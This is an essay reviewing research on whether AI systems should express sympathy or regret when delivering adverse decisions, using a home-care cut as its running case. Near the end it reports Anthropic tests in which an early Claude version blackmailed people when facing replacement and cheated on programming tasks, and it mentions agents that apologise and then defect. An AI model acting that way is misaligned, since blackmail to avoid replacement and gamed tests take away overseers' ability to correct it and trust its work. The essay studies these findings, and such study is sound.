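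Skilful human explanations raise the same problem. Greenberg concluded that an explanation works only if it seems honest and genuine, but a president who had invented the lost contracts might have seemed just as sincere. Binns and colleagues warn that some explanations could exploit people's biases to make a decision seem more just. Lindermayr and colleagues point out that a system can meet formal standards of fairness and still seem unjust to the people it affects. People may also be content with a system that treats them unfairly. Lindermayr and colleagues therefore want to help people judge fairness accurately, which is a better aim than satisfying them.

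Researchers could test messages by giving people a mix of correct and mistaken decisions, with enough information to tell them apart. A good message would lead people to accept the correct decisions and challenge the mistaken ones. Satisfaction scores cannot measure this, because a person who never notices an error may be satisfied.

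## Does it help when the machine says it is sorry?

An organisation that lets an AI announce losses also has to choose the wording, and language models easily produce warm wording. Researchers have tested both sympathy with someone's troubles and apologies for the AI's own mistakes. In the sympathy experiments, the AI had not caused the trouble, unlike a system that has just cut someone's home care.

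### Identical words under different labels

A sympathetic message may work because of what it contains or because of who the reader thinks wrote it. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) tested these effects separately in *AI can help people feel heard*. Participants described a complicated situation in their lives, and each received a reply of similar length from either another participant or Microsoft's Bing Chat. The researchers told some people the truth about who had written the reply and misled others, and 456 people rated the replies they received.

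The averages below, on a scale from 1 to 7, come from *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean-language course page that reanalyzes the team's public data. The first two columns of figures compare the real writers, and the last two compare the labels.

| Rating | AI wrote it | Human wrote it | Labelled AI | Labelled human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I felt heard | 5.74 | 5.17 | 5.13 | 5.81 |
| The reply was accurate | 5.92 | 5.24 | 5.44 | 5.75 |
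| The responder understood me | 5.79 | 5.07 | 5.09 | 5.80 |
| I felt connected to the responder | 4.71 | 4.07 | 3.94 | 4.88 |

Bing Chat's replies scored higher on all four ratings, but the AI label lowered all four. The label reduced people's sense of connection most, by about 0.9 points, and their view of the reply's accuracy least, by about 0.3. Wakslak told her university's press office (USC, 2024) that the benefit of an AI's message and the drawback of its label essentially cancelled each other out. So people who knew an AI had written to them felt about as heard as people who knew a human had.

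The human writers had no training, which may have made Bing Chat look better by comparison. But *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports a similar advantage for AI over experts, at least among outside raters.

The label's effect also depended on how the reader felt about Bing Chat. In the rerun data, the label lowered ratings of feeling heard by about 0.9 points among people who were neutral about Bing Chat, and the drop was about 0.4 points smaller for each additional point of liking. The effect may therefore shrink as people grow fonder of AI, or grow if they come to resent it.

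Bing Chat succeeded partly because it offered emotional support and held back on practical suggestions. That suits someone who wants to talk about a family problem. The woman in the home-care case needs to know how to appeal and who can help her at bedtime, so holding back on practical suggestions would be a fault in the letter to her.

### Understanding, shared feeling and care

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 people. In the first, participants described a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds and read a reply. A language model wrote every reply, but half of the participants believed that another person had written theirs, and they found the replies more empathic than the other half did.

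The difference was modest, with the two averages about a third of a standard deviation apart (d = 0.34). Zhao (2025) repeated the study for a university class, using a newer model and 272 people, and found a somewhat larger difference of 0.47 (*Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*).

Psychologists divide empathy into understanding what someone feels, sharing the feeling, and caring enough to want to help. Rubin and colleagues instructed the model to stress one of these at a time. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, people rated replies that showed understanding almost the same whether they thought a person or an AI had written them. Ratings of replies that stressed shared feeling or care dropped more when people thought an AI had written them. Zhao also found clear penalties for shared feeling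 and for care, but no clear penalty for understanding.

This fits Yin's results only in part. The label hardly changed how accurate people thought a reply was, but it made them feel less understood by the sender. So the woman may well agree that the letter is right about her evenings without feeling that the software understands her. An acknowledgement of harm needs only her agreement that it is accurate, whereas "I feel for you" depends on the parts of empathy that people are least willing to attribute to a machine.

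More recent work suggests that the label matters less than this. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, showed people advice to a friend facing a break-up, half of it written by GPT-4 and half by humans. In the first experiment, with 641 people, telling readers that an AI had written the advice did not significantly change any rating. In the second, with 500 people, the researchers repeated the label on every page, and the AI label lowered ratings of shared feeling from 3.41 to 3.08 out of 5 and of overall quality from 3.91 to 3.60.

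Three things limit how much we can conclude from the missing penalties. In the first experiment, the team excluded 288 of the original 931 participants because they could not correctly recall what the researchers had told them, so the label may have made little impression on the others too. In the second, the penalty for care narrowly missed the team's strict threshold for significance. And the participants were judging advice to somebody else, whereas Yin's and Rubin's participants were reading about their own troubles. Even so, shared feeling was again the only part of empathy with a clear penalty.

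### Preferring a person anyway

People do not always choose the source whose messages they rate higher. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026) describes studies in which participants could choose the source of an empathetic reply. They rated ChatGPT's replies as more empathetic, but they chose a human 57 to 62 per cent of the time across four studies, according to *The AI empathy paradox*, an article on the psychologist Michael Inzlicht's website. *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong and colleagues, 2026), a review of this research, also calls the result a paradox.

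It looks less paradoxical if people want something from a human besides well-written sentences. Rubin's participants could have an AI's reply at once or wait for a person's, and many waited. Some chose to wait just so that a human would read what they had written, even though no reply would follow. This gives the agency another reason to have an official read the woman's reply and to tell her that somebody has, which would probably mean more to her than another sympathetic paragraph.

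### Three ways for a chatbot to apologise

In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues tested apologies for an AI's own mistakes. The team included Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, the philosophers who argue that chatbots can give only rote apologies. It based its types of apology on Smith's twelve features. A rote apology was just "I'm sorry". An explanatory apology added how the mistake had happened, and an empathic one began "I'm so sorry" and described how the mistake might have affected the user.

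The 162 participants read conversations between a chatbot and a user called Alice. In each one, the chatbot made a mistake, Alice noticed it, and participants chose between two apologies. They made 1,326 choices in all.

| Mistake | Explanation | Empathic wording | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the wrong time for a booking | It overlooked a time difference | The mix-up may have caused confusion and inconvenience | Explanatory first, then empathic, then rote |
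| Suggests nursing or teaching to Alice, who likes problem-solving | Its assumption reflects stereotypes in its training data | Biased advice can unfairly limit people's choices | Empathic first, with no clear difference between the others |
| Invents a research paper | It writes from patterns in its training data without checking | False citations waste time and raise doubts about honesty | No clear preference |

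People preferred explanatory apologies overall. When they chose one, about half said they valued the explanation. When they rejected one, the most common complaints were that it contained unnecessary information (19 per cent) and that it made excuses or shifted the blame (12 per cent). The second complaint helps explain the result for the biased advice, because some participants thought the chatbot was using its training data to excuse its sexism.

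The explanations also differed in how specific they were. "I didn't account for the time zone difference" identifies what went wrong with Alice's booking. The explanation for the invented paper would fit almost any mistake a language model makes, which may be why it had no clear advantage. If the same holds for adverse decisions, "Your assessment left out your diabetes" should work better than "Automated systems sometimes make errors", provided the agency has checked that the diabetes was left out.

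The empathic apologies contain little about feeling. They differ from the rote ones only in the word "so" and a sentence about the mistake's effect on people, which is close to an acknowledgement of harm. When participants chose an empathic apology, their most common reason was that it recognised this effect (26 per cent), although nearly as many praised its sincere and warm style. Only about 2 per cent of those who rejected one complained of false emotion, but they had little to object to, because the chatbot had not claimed a strong emotion such as heartbreak.

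Participants who enjoyed chatting with AI were more likely to choose empathic apologies, and those who wanted to understand and control a chatbot were more likely to choose explanatory ones. When participants chose a rote apology, 61 per cent praised it for being short and direct. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that a long-term assistant might learn which style its user likes. That seems harmless for a wrong booking. But everyone affected by a benefits decision needs to know the reasons for it, and an assistant that adapted in this way could give people who enjoy chatting consolation instead.

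The experiment can't show whether saying sorry helps, because every version began with an apology. For an organisation deciding what its AI should write, the most useful comparison would have been a fourth version that only corrected the booking, or that described the mistake and its effect without "I'm sorry". The chatbot also fixed every mistake immediately, and Alice always thanked it, whereas the woman's evening visits might not come back for weeks, if they come back at all.

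### Who the machine blames

Another group of experiments measures whether people keep trusting a machine after it fails. Kim and Song (2021), in *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?*, had 193 people make 40 investment choices in a stock-market game with advice from an AI. After the advice failed, the AI apologised and blamed either itself or outside causes. Trust recovered better when a human-like AI blamed itself and when a machine-like AI blamed outside causes.

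People may apply social rules to a human-like agent and give it credit for admitting a mistake. They may expect a plain machine to be reliable and take an admission of fault as a sign that it is broken. The University of Michigan's *Robots who goof* (2021) likewise reports that the best way for a robot to regain a co-worker's trust often depends on how human it looks. The findings aren't entirely consistent, though. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, an online study with 37 people, AI agents that accepted blame and apologised sincerely seemed more intelligent and likeable than agents that blamed others.

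An organisation should not use these results to decide whom its software blames, because the cause of an error is a matter of fact. If the agency's system ignored a diagnosis that the nurse had recorded, the agency has to say so in its letter. Kim and Song's result suggests that a plain, machine-like system might win back more trust by blaming the nurse's form. But the woman would then ask for a new assessment, and the same software might ignore her diabetes again.

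A robot experiment shows even more clearly why trust is a poor measure of a good apology. In an online warehouse game, people checked ten boxes that a robot had picked, three of which were wrong. Depending on the group, the robot responded to each mistake by apologising, promising to do better or denying it, saying that it had picked the correct box and something else must have gone wrong. Each group had 80 participants, and further groups saw a robot that stayed silent or made no mistakes.

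Apologies worked better on participants who believed more strongly beforehand that the robot could have feelings and other experiences. So did the denial, which was false. Promises showed no such pattern, and participants' beliefs about how well the robot could plan and reason made no clear difference. The researchers measured these beliefs rather than assigning them, so participants who thought the robot could feel may also have differed in other ways. But the result gives designers a commercial reason to make machines seem able to feel, since the machines' apologies might then restore more trust.

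These participants had good reason not to trust the robot again, because it made its second and third mistakes after it had already apologised or promised to improve. *From Apology to Action* raises a similar problem with language-model agents, which may give "repair trust" as the reason for an apology and then defect against the agent they apologised to. If the agency's software keeps overlooking diagnoses, an apology that restores the woman's trust in it leaves her less protected than no apology would.

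### When a person apologises with AI's help

The agency might hope to avoid the drawbacks of an AI label by having an official sign what the software drafts. In *AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context*, Glikson and Asscher examined this kind of arrangement through three scenario studies of a conflict between colleagues. They were concerned that people who know a colleague used AI to communicate an apology may find it less genuine, and may then be less inclined to forgive.

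Research on sympathy and advice gives that concern some support. Some of Rubin's participants suspected, without prompting, that their supposedly human partner had used AI. The more AI help they suspected, the less empathic and supportive they found the reply. Zhao's smaller replication found a similar tendency, but it could easily be due to chance. Zhao wonders whether people are coming to accept such help, as long as they believe the message still comes from a person.

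Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, told people that medical advice came from a human, an AI or both. In the first study, with about 350 people per label, participants rated advice attributed to a human and an AI together as no more empathic or reliable than advice attributed to an AI alone. They rated both a little over a quarter of a standard deviation lower than advice attributed to a human. An official's involvement may therefore do little to make the woman's letter seem warmer if she knows that software helped to write it.

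An official who checks the file before signing can still make the letter much more accurate. Reis and colleagues also found that the label did not affect how easy people thought the advice was to understand. An agency that tells the woman about the software's part may therefore seem somewhat less warm, but this study gives no reason to expect that she will find the explanation harder to follow.

### Small mistakes and lasting losses

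Most of the apology experiments concern minor mistakes. Ashktorab and colleagues asked participants how angry each mistake would make them and whether they would stop using the chatbot. Answers averaged between 3.3 and 3.7 on a seven-point scale, slightly toward disagreement, and some participants thought the biased advice needed no apology. An apology that smooths over a wrong booking could seem insulting to someone who has lost her help at bedtime, or it could matter more to her because she is more distressed. These experiments can't show which guess is right.

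The sympathy experiments are better in this respect because many participants described real troubles. One participant in Yin's study had a partner who had been seriously injured by a car. But Bing Chat had not caused the injury, and people may accept comfort from a machine that has done them no harm yet resent the same words from the system that decided against them.

Of these experiments, only Yu, Xiong and Shen's had a machine turn people down. They found that a chatbot lost its advantage over a human if it apologised with emotion. Their customers were making ordinary service requests, so the result may not carry over to home care, but it is a reason not to assume that added emotion is harmless.

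Repetition may matter as well. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* compared 3,265 replies by six models with 1,290 by humans. A single template of moves, such as paraphrasing someone's situation and validating their feelings, matched between 83 and 90 per cent of the models' replies in the main sample. People like such a reply when they see it once. But a person who depends on a public agency may get letters from it for years, and by the fourth she may recognise the pattern and skip to the figures, even though the model wrote each letter afresh.

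These experiments measured whether people felt heard, which apology they preferred or how much they trusted the machine. Their biggest weakness is that none tested whether people understood why a decision had gone against them, or whether they challenged it when it was wrong. The comprehensibility ratings in the medical study come closest, but people can find a text clear and still misunderstand it, and those participants had no decision to contest.

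A test could fill this gap by including both correct and mistaken benefit cuts and varying only one sentence in the notices. Some readers would get no added sentence, some an acknowledgement of what they would lose, and some "I'm so sorry". The researchers would count the appeals and ask everyone to explain why the benefit was cut.

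## Is it deceptive for an AI to express regret?

Wording that comforts people can also mislead them. Suppose the agency's system ends its letter about the woman's home care with "I deeply regret this decision". An expression of regret is hard to call simply true or false, but people can deceive without stating a falsehood. For example, a press officer who answers every question about a factory's pollution by describing the trees it has planted may say nothing untrue and still mislead listeners about the pollution.

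### What a machine can mislead people about

Danaher (2020), in *Robot Betrayal*, counts a robot as deceptive if three conditions hold. The robot gives a signal, such as a sentence or a facial expression. The signal goes against what people normally expect of such signals, usually because it is false or misleading. The signal also serves some further purpose, either the robot's own or somebody else's. Danaher writes about robots with bodies, but the definition applies equally well to a system that only writes letters.

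He then sorts deceptions by their subject:

- **External state deception** concerns the world outside the machine. The agency's system would be guilty of it if it wrote "Your assessment shows that you can get to bed alone" when the assessment showed nothing of the kind.
- **Hidden state deception** conceals something the machine can do. In an example Danaher takes from Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues (2017), in *Averting Robot Eyes*, a robot seems to look away from someone while a concealed camera goes on recording. The agency's version might be a chatbot that asks the woman kindly about her evenings and uses her answers to estimate whether she will appeal.
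- **Superficial state deception** suggests a capacity or inner state that the machine lacks. "I deeply regret this decision" belongs here if the system has no regret.

Kaminski and her co-authors proposed "honest anthropomorphism" as a design principle for home robots. In *Robot Eyes Wide Shut*, Leong and Selinger (2019) developed the idea into a classification of dishonest anthropomorphism, the use of human-like features that give people a false impression of what a machine is or does. Danaher objects that this label lumps hidden and superficial states together. He thinks hidden states are the serious problem and that showing a feeling is usually not deception.

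Danaher's reason is that people can't observe each other's feelings directly either. His partner has to judge from his behaviour whether he loves her. If a robot consistently behaves as though it cares for someone, he argues, that person has as good a reason to believe it cares as anyone ever has to believe that another person does. He calls this view ethical behaviourism. It is a claim about evidence, and he leaves open what feelings are.

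Even on this generous view, the agency's sentence is weak evidence of regret. Danaher says painting eyes on a robot shouldn't convince anyone that it can see, because one has to check whether it follows people around the room or can describe their clothes. A single line of regret in a letter is rather like the painted eyes. A system that behaved regretfully might look for another source of evening help, or alert an official to a rule that keeps leaving people alone at bedtime. If it instead writes the same line in ten thousand letters and handles the next file as before, its behaviour contradicts its words, and Danaher would accept that the words deceive. The woman sees only her own letter, so she can't tell whether the system's behaviour matches its words.

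Ethical behaviourism also seems less convincing for language models than for the robots Danaher had in mind. A model learns from text in which people who deliver bad news say they are sorry, so it could say the same whether or not it had any state resembling regret. Its words are therefore weak evidence of such a state, unless researchers can find one in the model by other means.

### Levels of claimed humanity

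Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026) take a stricter view in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, a workshop paper they call a preliminary draft. They grade a system by whether it claims to be human-like, to have agency (pursuing goals under its own control) or to have selfhood (a lasting identity with feelings and desires). The sentences in the table apply these levels to the woman's case.

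| Level | What the system claims | Possible wording | When Babel and colleagues might allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing human | A printed figure with no sentences | Cleaning robots, drones and similar machines |
| 1 | A human-like manner, with a reminder that it is a machine | "I am only a program, but my calculation gives 12 hours." | Most applications |
| 2 | Agency, with no such reminder | "I looked at your assessment and set your hours at 12." | Where there is a strong reason, such as helping children learn |
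| 3 | Selfhood, including feelings | "I deeply regret this decision." | Rare emergencies, such as keeping a suicidal person talking |

They also want users to give informed consent beforehand, through a proper conversation about the risks. A notice about home care is not an emergency, and the woman has not given this consent, so they would rule out "I deeply regret this decision".

According to Babel and colleagues, one corrective statement can bring a system back to Level 1. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that says it loves to vacuum can add that it is only a robot and doesn't really love anything. With the same correction, the woman's letter would end, "I deeply regret this decision. Please remember that I am a program and cannot really regret things." This is more candid, but the second sentence takes away any comfort the first one gave, and she might reasonably wonder why the agency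 included either.

The levels are less useful for judging whether a sentence is false. If software set her hours, "I set your hours at 12" is accurate, and she learns from it that no nurse made the decision. Babel and colleagues would still place it at Level 2 and call it implicit deception. They also call artificial selfhood "an explicit lie" but say they are agnostic about whether AI can be sentient, and these positions are hard to reconcile. A high level is a good reason to look closely at a sentence, but it doesn't show that the sentence misleads anyone or that being misled harms them.

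### What insincere sorrow might damage

Porra, Lacity and Parks (2019), in *Can Computer Based Human-Likeness Endanger Humanness?*, object to machines expressing sorrow, even in routine messages. They accept that a digital assistant can properly state facts, make requests, give commitments and even change someone's status, as in "Your application is now approved". But when the assistant says, "I am sorry that your credit card cannot be authorized", they argue that it is lying because nobody in particular is sorry.

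Calling "I am sorry" a lie is too strong, since it can be insincere without being false, but it is still reasonable to ask whose sorrow it is. If no official has read the woman's letter, the agency can't answer that the regret belongs to a member of staff.

Porra and colleagues also fear a much larger harm. They think humans became what they are by feeling things together over many generations, and that living among machines that show feelings without having any could erode this ability. Their argument relies on Jung, Heidegger and Porra's own theory of how humans form colonies. They offer little evidence that this erosion is happening, and mostly call it "conceivable" and ask for more research. Monti et al. (2026) raise a related concern about dehumanisation, but they studied Replika, a companion chatbot. Someone who gets two letters a year from a benefits agency has a very different relationship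 with the agency's software.

Porra and colleagues' worry about language is easier to believe. If a machine is "sorry" about every declined card, they ask, what can people say when they really feel sorry? "We regret to inform you" has already lost much of its meaning through overuse. One agency's letters would make little difference, but if many organisations gave their software the same tender phrases, those phrases could lose their meaning too.

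Other critics focus on the choices people make. Marchegiani (2024), in *Undisclosed Conversational AIs*, argues that some false beliefs undermine a person's autonomy, their ability to act on their own values, and offers two tests for identifying such beliefs. The intention test picks out beliefs that must be true for a person's choice to match their intention. Someone who boards a train to Cambridge believing it goes to Oxford fails to do what they intended. The materiality test, adapted from a British court ruling on what doctors must tell patients, picks out anything a reasonable person in the same position would take into account.

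Marchegiani's essay is about people who don't know they are talking to a machine, such as a user who stays polite to a help-desk chatbot to avoid hurting its feelings. But Babel and colleagues report that in a later paper Marchegiani finds a similar problem among people who do know, because they may still apply human norms where those norms don't fit.

Suppose the woman means to appeal only if nobody has weighed her case properly. She reads "I deeply regret this decision" and infers that whoever made it hesitated and looked for an alternative, as a regretful person probably would, so she decides not to appeal. If the system did neither, she has acted against her own intention. Any reasonable person would want to know that before giving up eight hours of care a week.

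### Calming someone who should object

Harland and colleagues list the power to "soothe disharmony" among the advantages of an apology. This is probably an advantage for a customer whose barista robot has made the wrong coffee. But when an agency writes to a woman about an adverse decision, calming her helps her only if the decision was right. The agency usually can't tell whether the decision was right when it sends the letter, so it can't reserve soothing words for people who have no grounds to object.

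A sorrowful official could calm her in the same way. But an official troubled by a file may read it again, and someone who writes "I deeply regret this" in every case will start to feel foolish. So a human's regret is often some evidence of how much thought went into the decision. Software can easily add the phrase to every letter, even when no one has looked at the file.

Nobody knows how large this risk is. Babel and colleagues describe an experiment in which a small humanoid robot tried to influence people's guesses about the number of jelly beans in a jar. It had significantly more influence when it told them that using its guess would make it happy than when it cited its computer vision. But remorse made no detectable difference in Arbel-Groissman's experiments on suing doctors, and Yu, Xiong and Shen's chatbots lost their advantage over humans when they apologized emotionally. A show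 of sorrow might therefore annoy the woman whose hours were cut by mistake instead of calming her. An agency that uses one can't be sure it will work, and if it does, she is the one harmed.

### "Sorry" as a courtesy

The simplest defence of machine regret is that hardly anyone takes it literally. Danaher discusses an account by Isaac and Bridewell in which different conversations have different standing norms. Speakers normally aim to tell the truth, but sometimes they mainly aim to be polite. A man asked for his opinion of a friend's poem may reply, "you must have put a lot of work into it", which evades the question but stays within the limits that friends expect. Isaac and Bridewell would call a remark deceptive only if it broke the norms of the conversation and served some other agenda.

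People often say "sorry" as a formality. Ashktorab and colleagues mention the telephone operator who says "Sorry for the delay" because the script requires it. Callers don't assume that the operator feels bad about their wait, and they would have no more reason to be misled if a chatbot used the same words.

In considering this reply, Porra and colleagues agree that companies routinely have staff express feelings nobody has, and they would like the practice to stop. But they see an important difference between staff and software. If a caller mentions that his wife died last week, the operator can abandon the script and tell him how sorry she is. Software that has no feelings can't do this, however much its wording changes. So the courtesy defence is most convincing for small matters, such as a delay, where nobody needs more than scripted politeness. It is less convincing when a person has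 just lost her evening care, because she may well be hoping for sympathy that someone actually feels.

The defence also limits what the courtesy can achieve, because if readers discount "sorry" completely, the word can't comfort them by conveying sorrow. It can still be polite, which has some value in an official letter. But an organisation that chooses "I deeply regret" over "sorry" presumably hopes that readers won't discount it, so it can't also argue that nobody takes such phrases seriously.

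### Readers who know it is a machine

Krueger and Roberts (2024), in *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions*, offer a different defence. They think people who interact with human-like AI engage in make-believe, imagining that the machine has a life of its own. A theatregoer who weeps for Ophelia still knows that the actress is alive. If chatbot users are like theatregoers, the chatbot's professed feelings needn't deceive them.

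But people can be influenced by something they know is fiction. Neuroscience News quotes Roberts's own warning that AI characters can seem friendly and convincing even when they are unreliable, and may persuade users of falsehoods. *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) accepts that the comparison with fiction is illuminating but denies that it removes the ethical concerns, including exploitation and emotional dependency.

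Make-believe also needs a willing participant. Someone who downloads a companion app has some idea that it involves pretence and can stop using it, whereas the woman opened a letter to find out who would help her to bed. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 ethical studies of human-like chatbots and found no case for approving or rejecting them all. Whether a feature is permissible depends partly on whether the provider discloses it, whether it suits the context and whether users knowingly take part in the pretence. The agency could easily meet the first condition by stating that software wrote the letter, but it would have trouble meeting the other two.

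Danaher describes Damiano and Dumouchel's further argument that human-like cues trigger emotional reactions directly. People respond to a sad face before forming any belief about what lies behind it, so they needn't hold a false belief, and there is no deception. This may be right, but it is not very reassuring. If the woman softens when she reads "I deeply regret this decision", despite knowing that software wrote it, telling her again that it is software won't undo the effect. The sentence would influence her without deceiving her, and she could still fail to make an appeal she ought to have made.

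### Does leaving out feeling mean indifference?

A letter with no warmth can mislead people too. If the woman reads only "Your home help will be 12 hours a week", she may conclude that nobody at the agency cares about her. That could be as false as believing that the software feels sorrow, since the officials who run the programme may care a good deal.

Some of the studies in the review by Ferrario and colleagues defend human-like wording because it may make people more open to accepting care. The review also summarises a 2025 meta-analysis by Klein, which found that human-like cues in text chatbots improved people's social responses, such as trust and rapport, by a small amount on average, though the effect varied with the kind of cue and the task. An organisation would therefore probably lose a little by removing every such cue.

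An AI can also acknowledge harm without expressing sorrow. Porra and colleagues recommend the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's advice that designers write about the user and leave the machine out. He preferred "To begin the lesson, press RETURN" to "I will begin the lesson when you press RETURN". In the woman's letter, "You will be alone at bedtime from 1 July, and you can ask for a new assessment before then" follows this advice. It acknowledges the harm without using "I", and the mention of bedtime strongly suggests that the writer considered her evenings.

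Porra and colleagues' other suggestion is less suitable. They propose that a machine begin each encounter by explaining, "I have been programmed to express feelings to appear polite", and offer to switch the feelings off. This might work for a voice assistant that somebody uses every day. On a benefits notice, the woman would first read an explanation of why the software expresses feelings, when the agency could have left the feelings out.

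### Three questions to ask of a sentence

These arguments suggest three questions that an organisation can ask about any expression of feeling before its AI uses it.

The first question is whether the sentence creates a false belief. That depends on what readers are likely to conclude, which may go beyond the literal meaning, so the organisation should consider who its readers are. Ethel Jacobs, whose hours Arkansas cut, had Alzheimer's disease, and a phrase that a healthy official reads as a formality might seem to her like a message from someone who knew her. An unfounded belief counts too, even if nobody can show that it is false.

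The second question is whether the person would mind learning the truth. This is close to Marchegiani's materiality test, and it separates trivial misunderstandings from serious ones. Few callers would mind learning that "Sorry for the delay" came from a script. People would have much more reason to mind if they had changed their plans because of a sentence or confided in its supposed author.

The third question is whether the belief benefits the organisation while harming the person. Danaher illustrates this with the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Roxane falls in love with a handsome young man because of letters Cyrano wrote for him. Danaher wants people to ask whose motives a robot's signals serve. If the woman doesn't appeal, the agency saves the cost of eight hours of care a week, whereas a doctor's white lie to a frightened patient may at least be for the patient's benefit.

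A sentence that creates no false belief isn't deceptive, though it may be bad for other reasons. If it creates a false belief that the person would mind having, the organisation shouldn't use it. Using it is worse if the organisation benefits from that belief.

Readers may see feelings in wording that contains none. In *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction*, Axelsson and Shevlin (2026) separate the human qualities that people perceive in a robot from those that developers design into it, and hold developers responsible only for the second kind. If the woman senses pity in a bare figure of 12 hours, the agency didn't put it there. The agency can't use that excuse when a language model adds a regretful sentence unprompted, because it can read samples of the letters and instruct the model not to add such sentences.

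| Sentence in the woman's letter | Creates a false belief? | Would she mind? | Serves the agency at her cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We are sorry that your hours are going down." | Probably not about feeling | Unlikely | Hardly |
| "I'm sorry you are facing this." | Possibly | Depends on what she has confided | Possibly |
| "I deeply regret this decision." | Yes | Yes, if it affects whether she appeals | Yes, if she drops a good appeal |
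| "This was painful for me." | Yes, if she believes it | Yes | Yes, if she holds back to spare it |

"We are sorry" is the safest of the four, because "we" refers to the agency and few people imagine an agency feeling sorrow. Its main danger is that, if no reasons come before it, she may take it as an admission of a mistake.

"I'm sorry you are facing this" is harder to judge. Most readers would pass over it at the foot of a letter that names software as its author. In a chat, after the woman has described lying awake for fear of falling, the same words could seem to come from someone moved by her account. She might then confide more than she would have written on a form. The system would do better to acknowledge her fear and explain how to get a fall alarm.

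If an agency's AI writes "I deeply regret this decision" to a woman harmed by the decision, the sentence misleads her in two ways. It suggests a feeling that the agency has no grounds to report, and it suggests that the decider wishes the decision had gone the other way, when the agency stands by it. An official who had read her file and felt torn about the decision could honestly write and sign the same sentence.

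"This was painful for me" is the most blatant claim of feeling, but it may deceive fewer people because many would find it ridiculous coming from a program. Those who did believe it would have the added burden of wanting to reassure the program, as people naturally do when someone is in pain. Ferrario and colleagues' review includes the argument that people injure their own dignity when they treat a chatbot as a member of the moral community. Whether or not that is true in general, a woman who has just lost her evening care shouldn't be made to feel that she should comfort the software.

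## Does an AI have any regret to report, and should it say that it has nothing at stake?

An AI's statement "I deeply regret this decision" would be easier to defend if the AI had some state resembling regret and could report it reliably. The statement is weak evidence of such a state, so researchers have begun to look inside models for states that work like emotions.

### How Anthropic found emotion patterns in Claude

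In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. As a model reads or writes, it turns each word or part of a word into long lists of numbers, called activations, which determine what it writes next. The team looked for patterns of activations that correspond to particular emotions.

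1. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "desperate" and "guilty".
2. For each word, Claude wrote 1,200 one-paragraph stories, 12 on each of 100 topics, about a character who has that emotion.
3. They fed the stories back into the model and averaged its activations for each emotion. They started at the 50th word or word-part, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
4. They subtracted the average across all the emotions, which left whatever was distinctive about each one: v(e) = h(e) − h, where h(e) is the average for one emotion and h is the average for all 171.
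5. They removed patterns that also varied a lot in emotionally neutral text.

To check that the patterns tracked more than emotional words, the team gave the model versions of a message from someone who had taken Tylenol for back pain, varying only the dose. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern weaker.

They then added patterns to the model's activations, a method known as steering, to test whether the patterns affect behaviour. In one experiment, Claude chose between two activities at a time from a list of 64, and the team turned its choices into ratings like those of chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. When the team added the "blissful" pattern while the model read an activity, the activity's rating rose by 212 points on average, and adding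 the "hostile" pattern lowered it by 303.

Steering also changed how often the model misbehaved. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a test in which Claude works as an email assistant at an invented company. It learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge of this is having an affair. An early, unreleased version blackmailed people in 22 per cent of runs across a set of such scenarios. Adding the "desperate" pattern increased that rate, and adding "calm" reduced it. The two patterns had the same effects on cheating in programming tasks that the model could not complete honestly.

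These effects are the reason for the term "functional emotion", which means an internal state that influences behaviour as an emotion would, whether or not the AI feels anything.

### Patterns, moods and experience

A person's regret usually lasts for a while, but the emotion patterns in Claude are mostly local, meaning they represent whichever emotion matters for the words the model is reading or about to write. If Claude writes a story about a frightened child, the "afraid" pattern follows the child's fear and may fade when the story ends. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting activity that amounts to a mood of Claude's own. The model can look back at the patterns from earlier in a conversation, so it might keep track of an emotion that way without being in a lasting mood.

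Locality makes regret hard to find even with access to the activations. If engineers saw the "guilty" pattern while the agency's system was writing "I deeply regret this decision", it might be there because the model was writing about regret, as it would be if the model were writing a fictional character's apology. A "sad" pattern while the system read the woman's file might represent her sadness. Better evidence would be a pattern that was active while the system was setting her hours and changed what it did, perhaps by making it check the assessment again. The team's case studies concern misconduct such as blackmail and cheating, not decisions about benefits.

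The study also cannot show whether Claude feels anything, as Anthropic acknowledges. The researchers measured which patterns were active and what happened when they changed them. They would expect the same measurements from a system that felt desperate and from one that felt nothing but had learned how desperate people behave.

In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, the neuroscientist Nicole Rust compares the word "emotion" to "memory". A person who remembers something has an experience, but a laptop's memory only stores and retrieves information. "Emotion" could likewise refer to a function alone, though Rust thinks another word would cause less confusion. She writes that there is no evidence that Claude has feelings, and at one point that it does not experience them. The second claim is stronger, and Anthropic's study doesn't establish it.

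### Do the patterns represent emotions at all?

Some critics think even "functional emotion" is too generous a term. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that the model may represent situations, such as running out of options under pressure, rather than emotions. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a researcher who looks for desperation will find a pattern that correlates with it. Steering with that pattern would change the model's behavior only because the pattern partly overlaps with the real cause.

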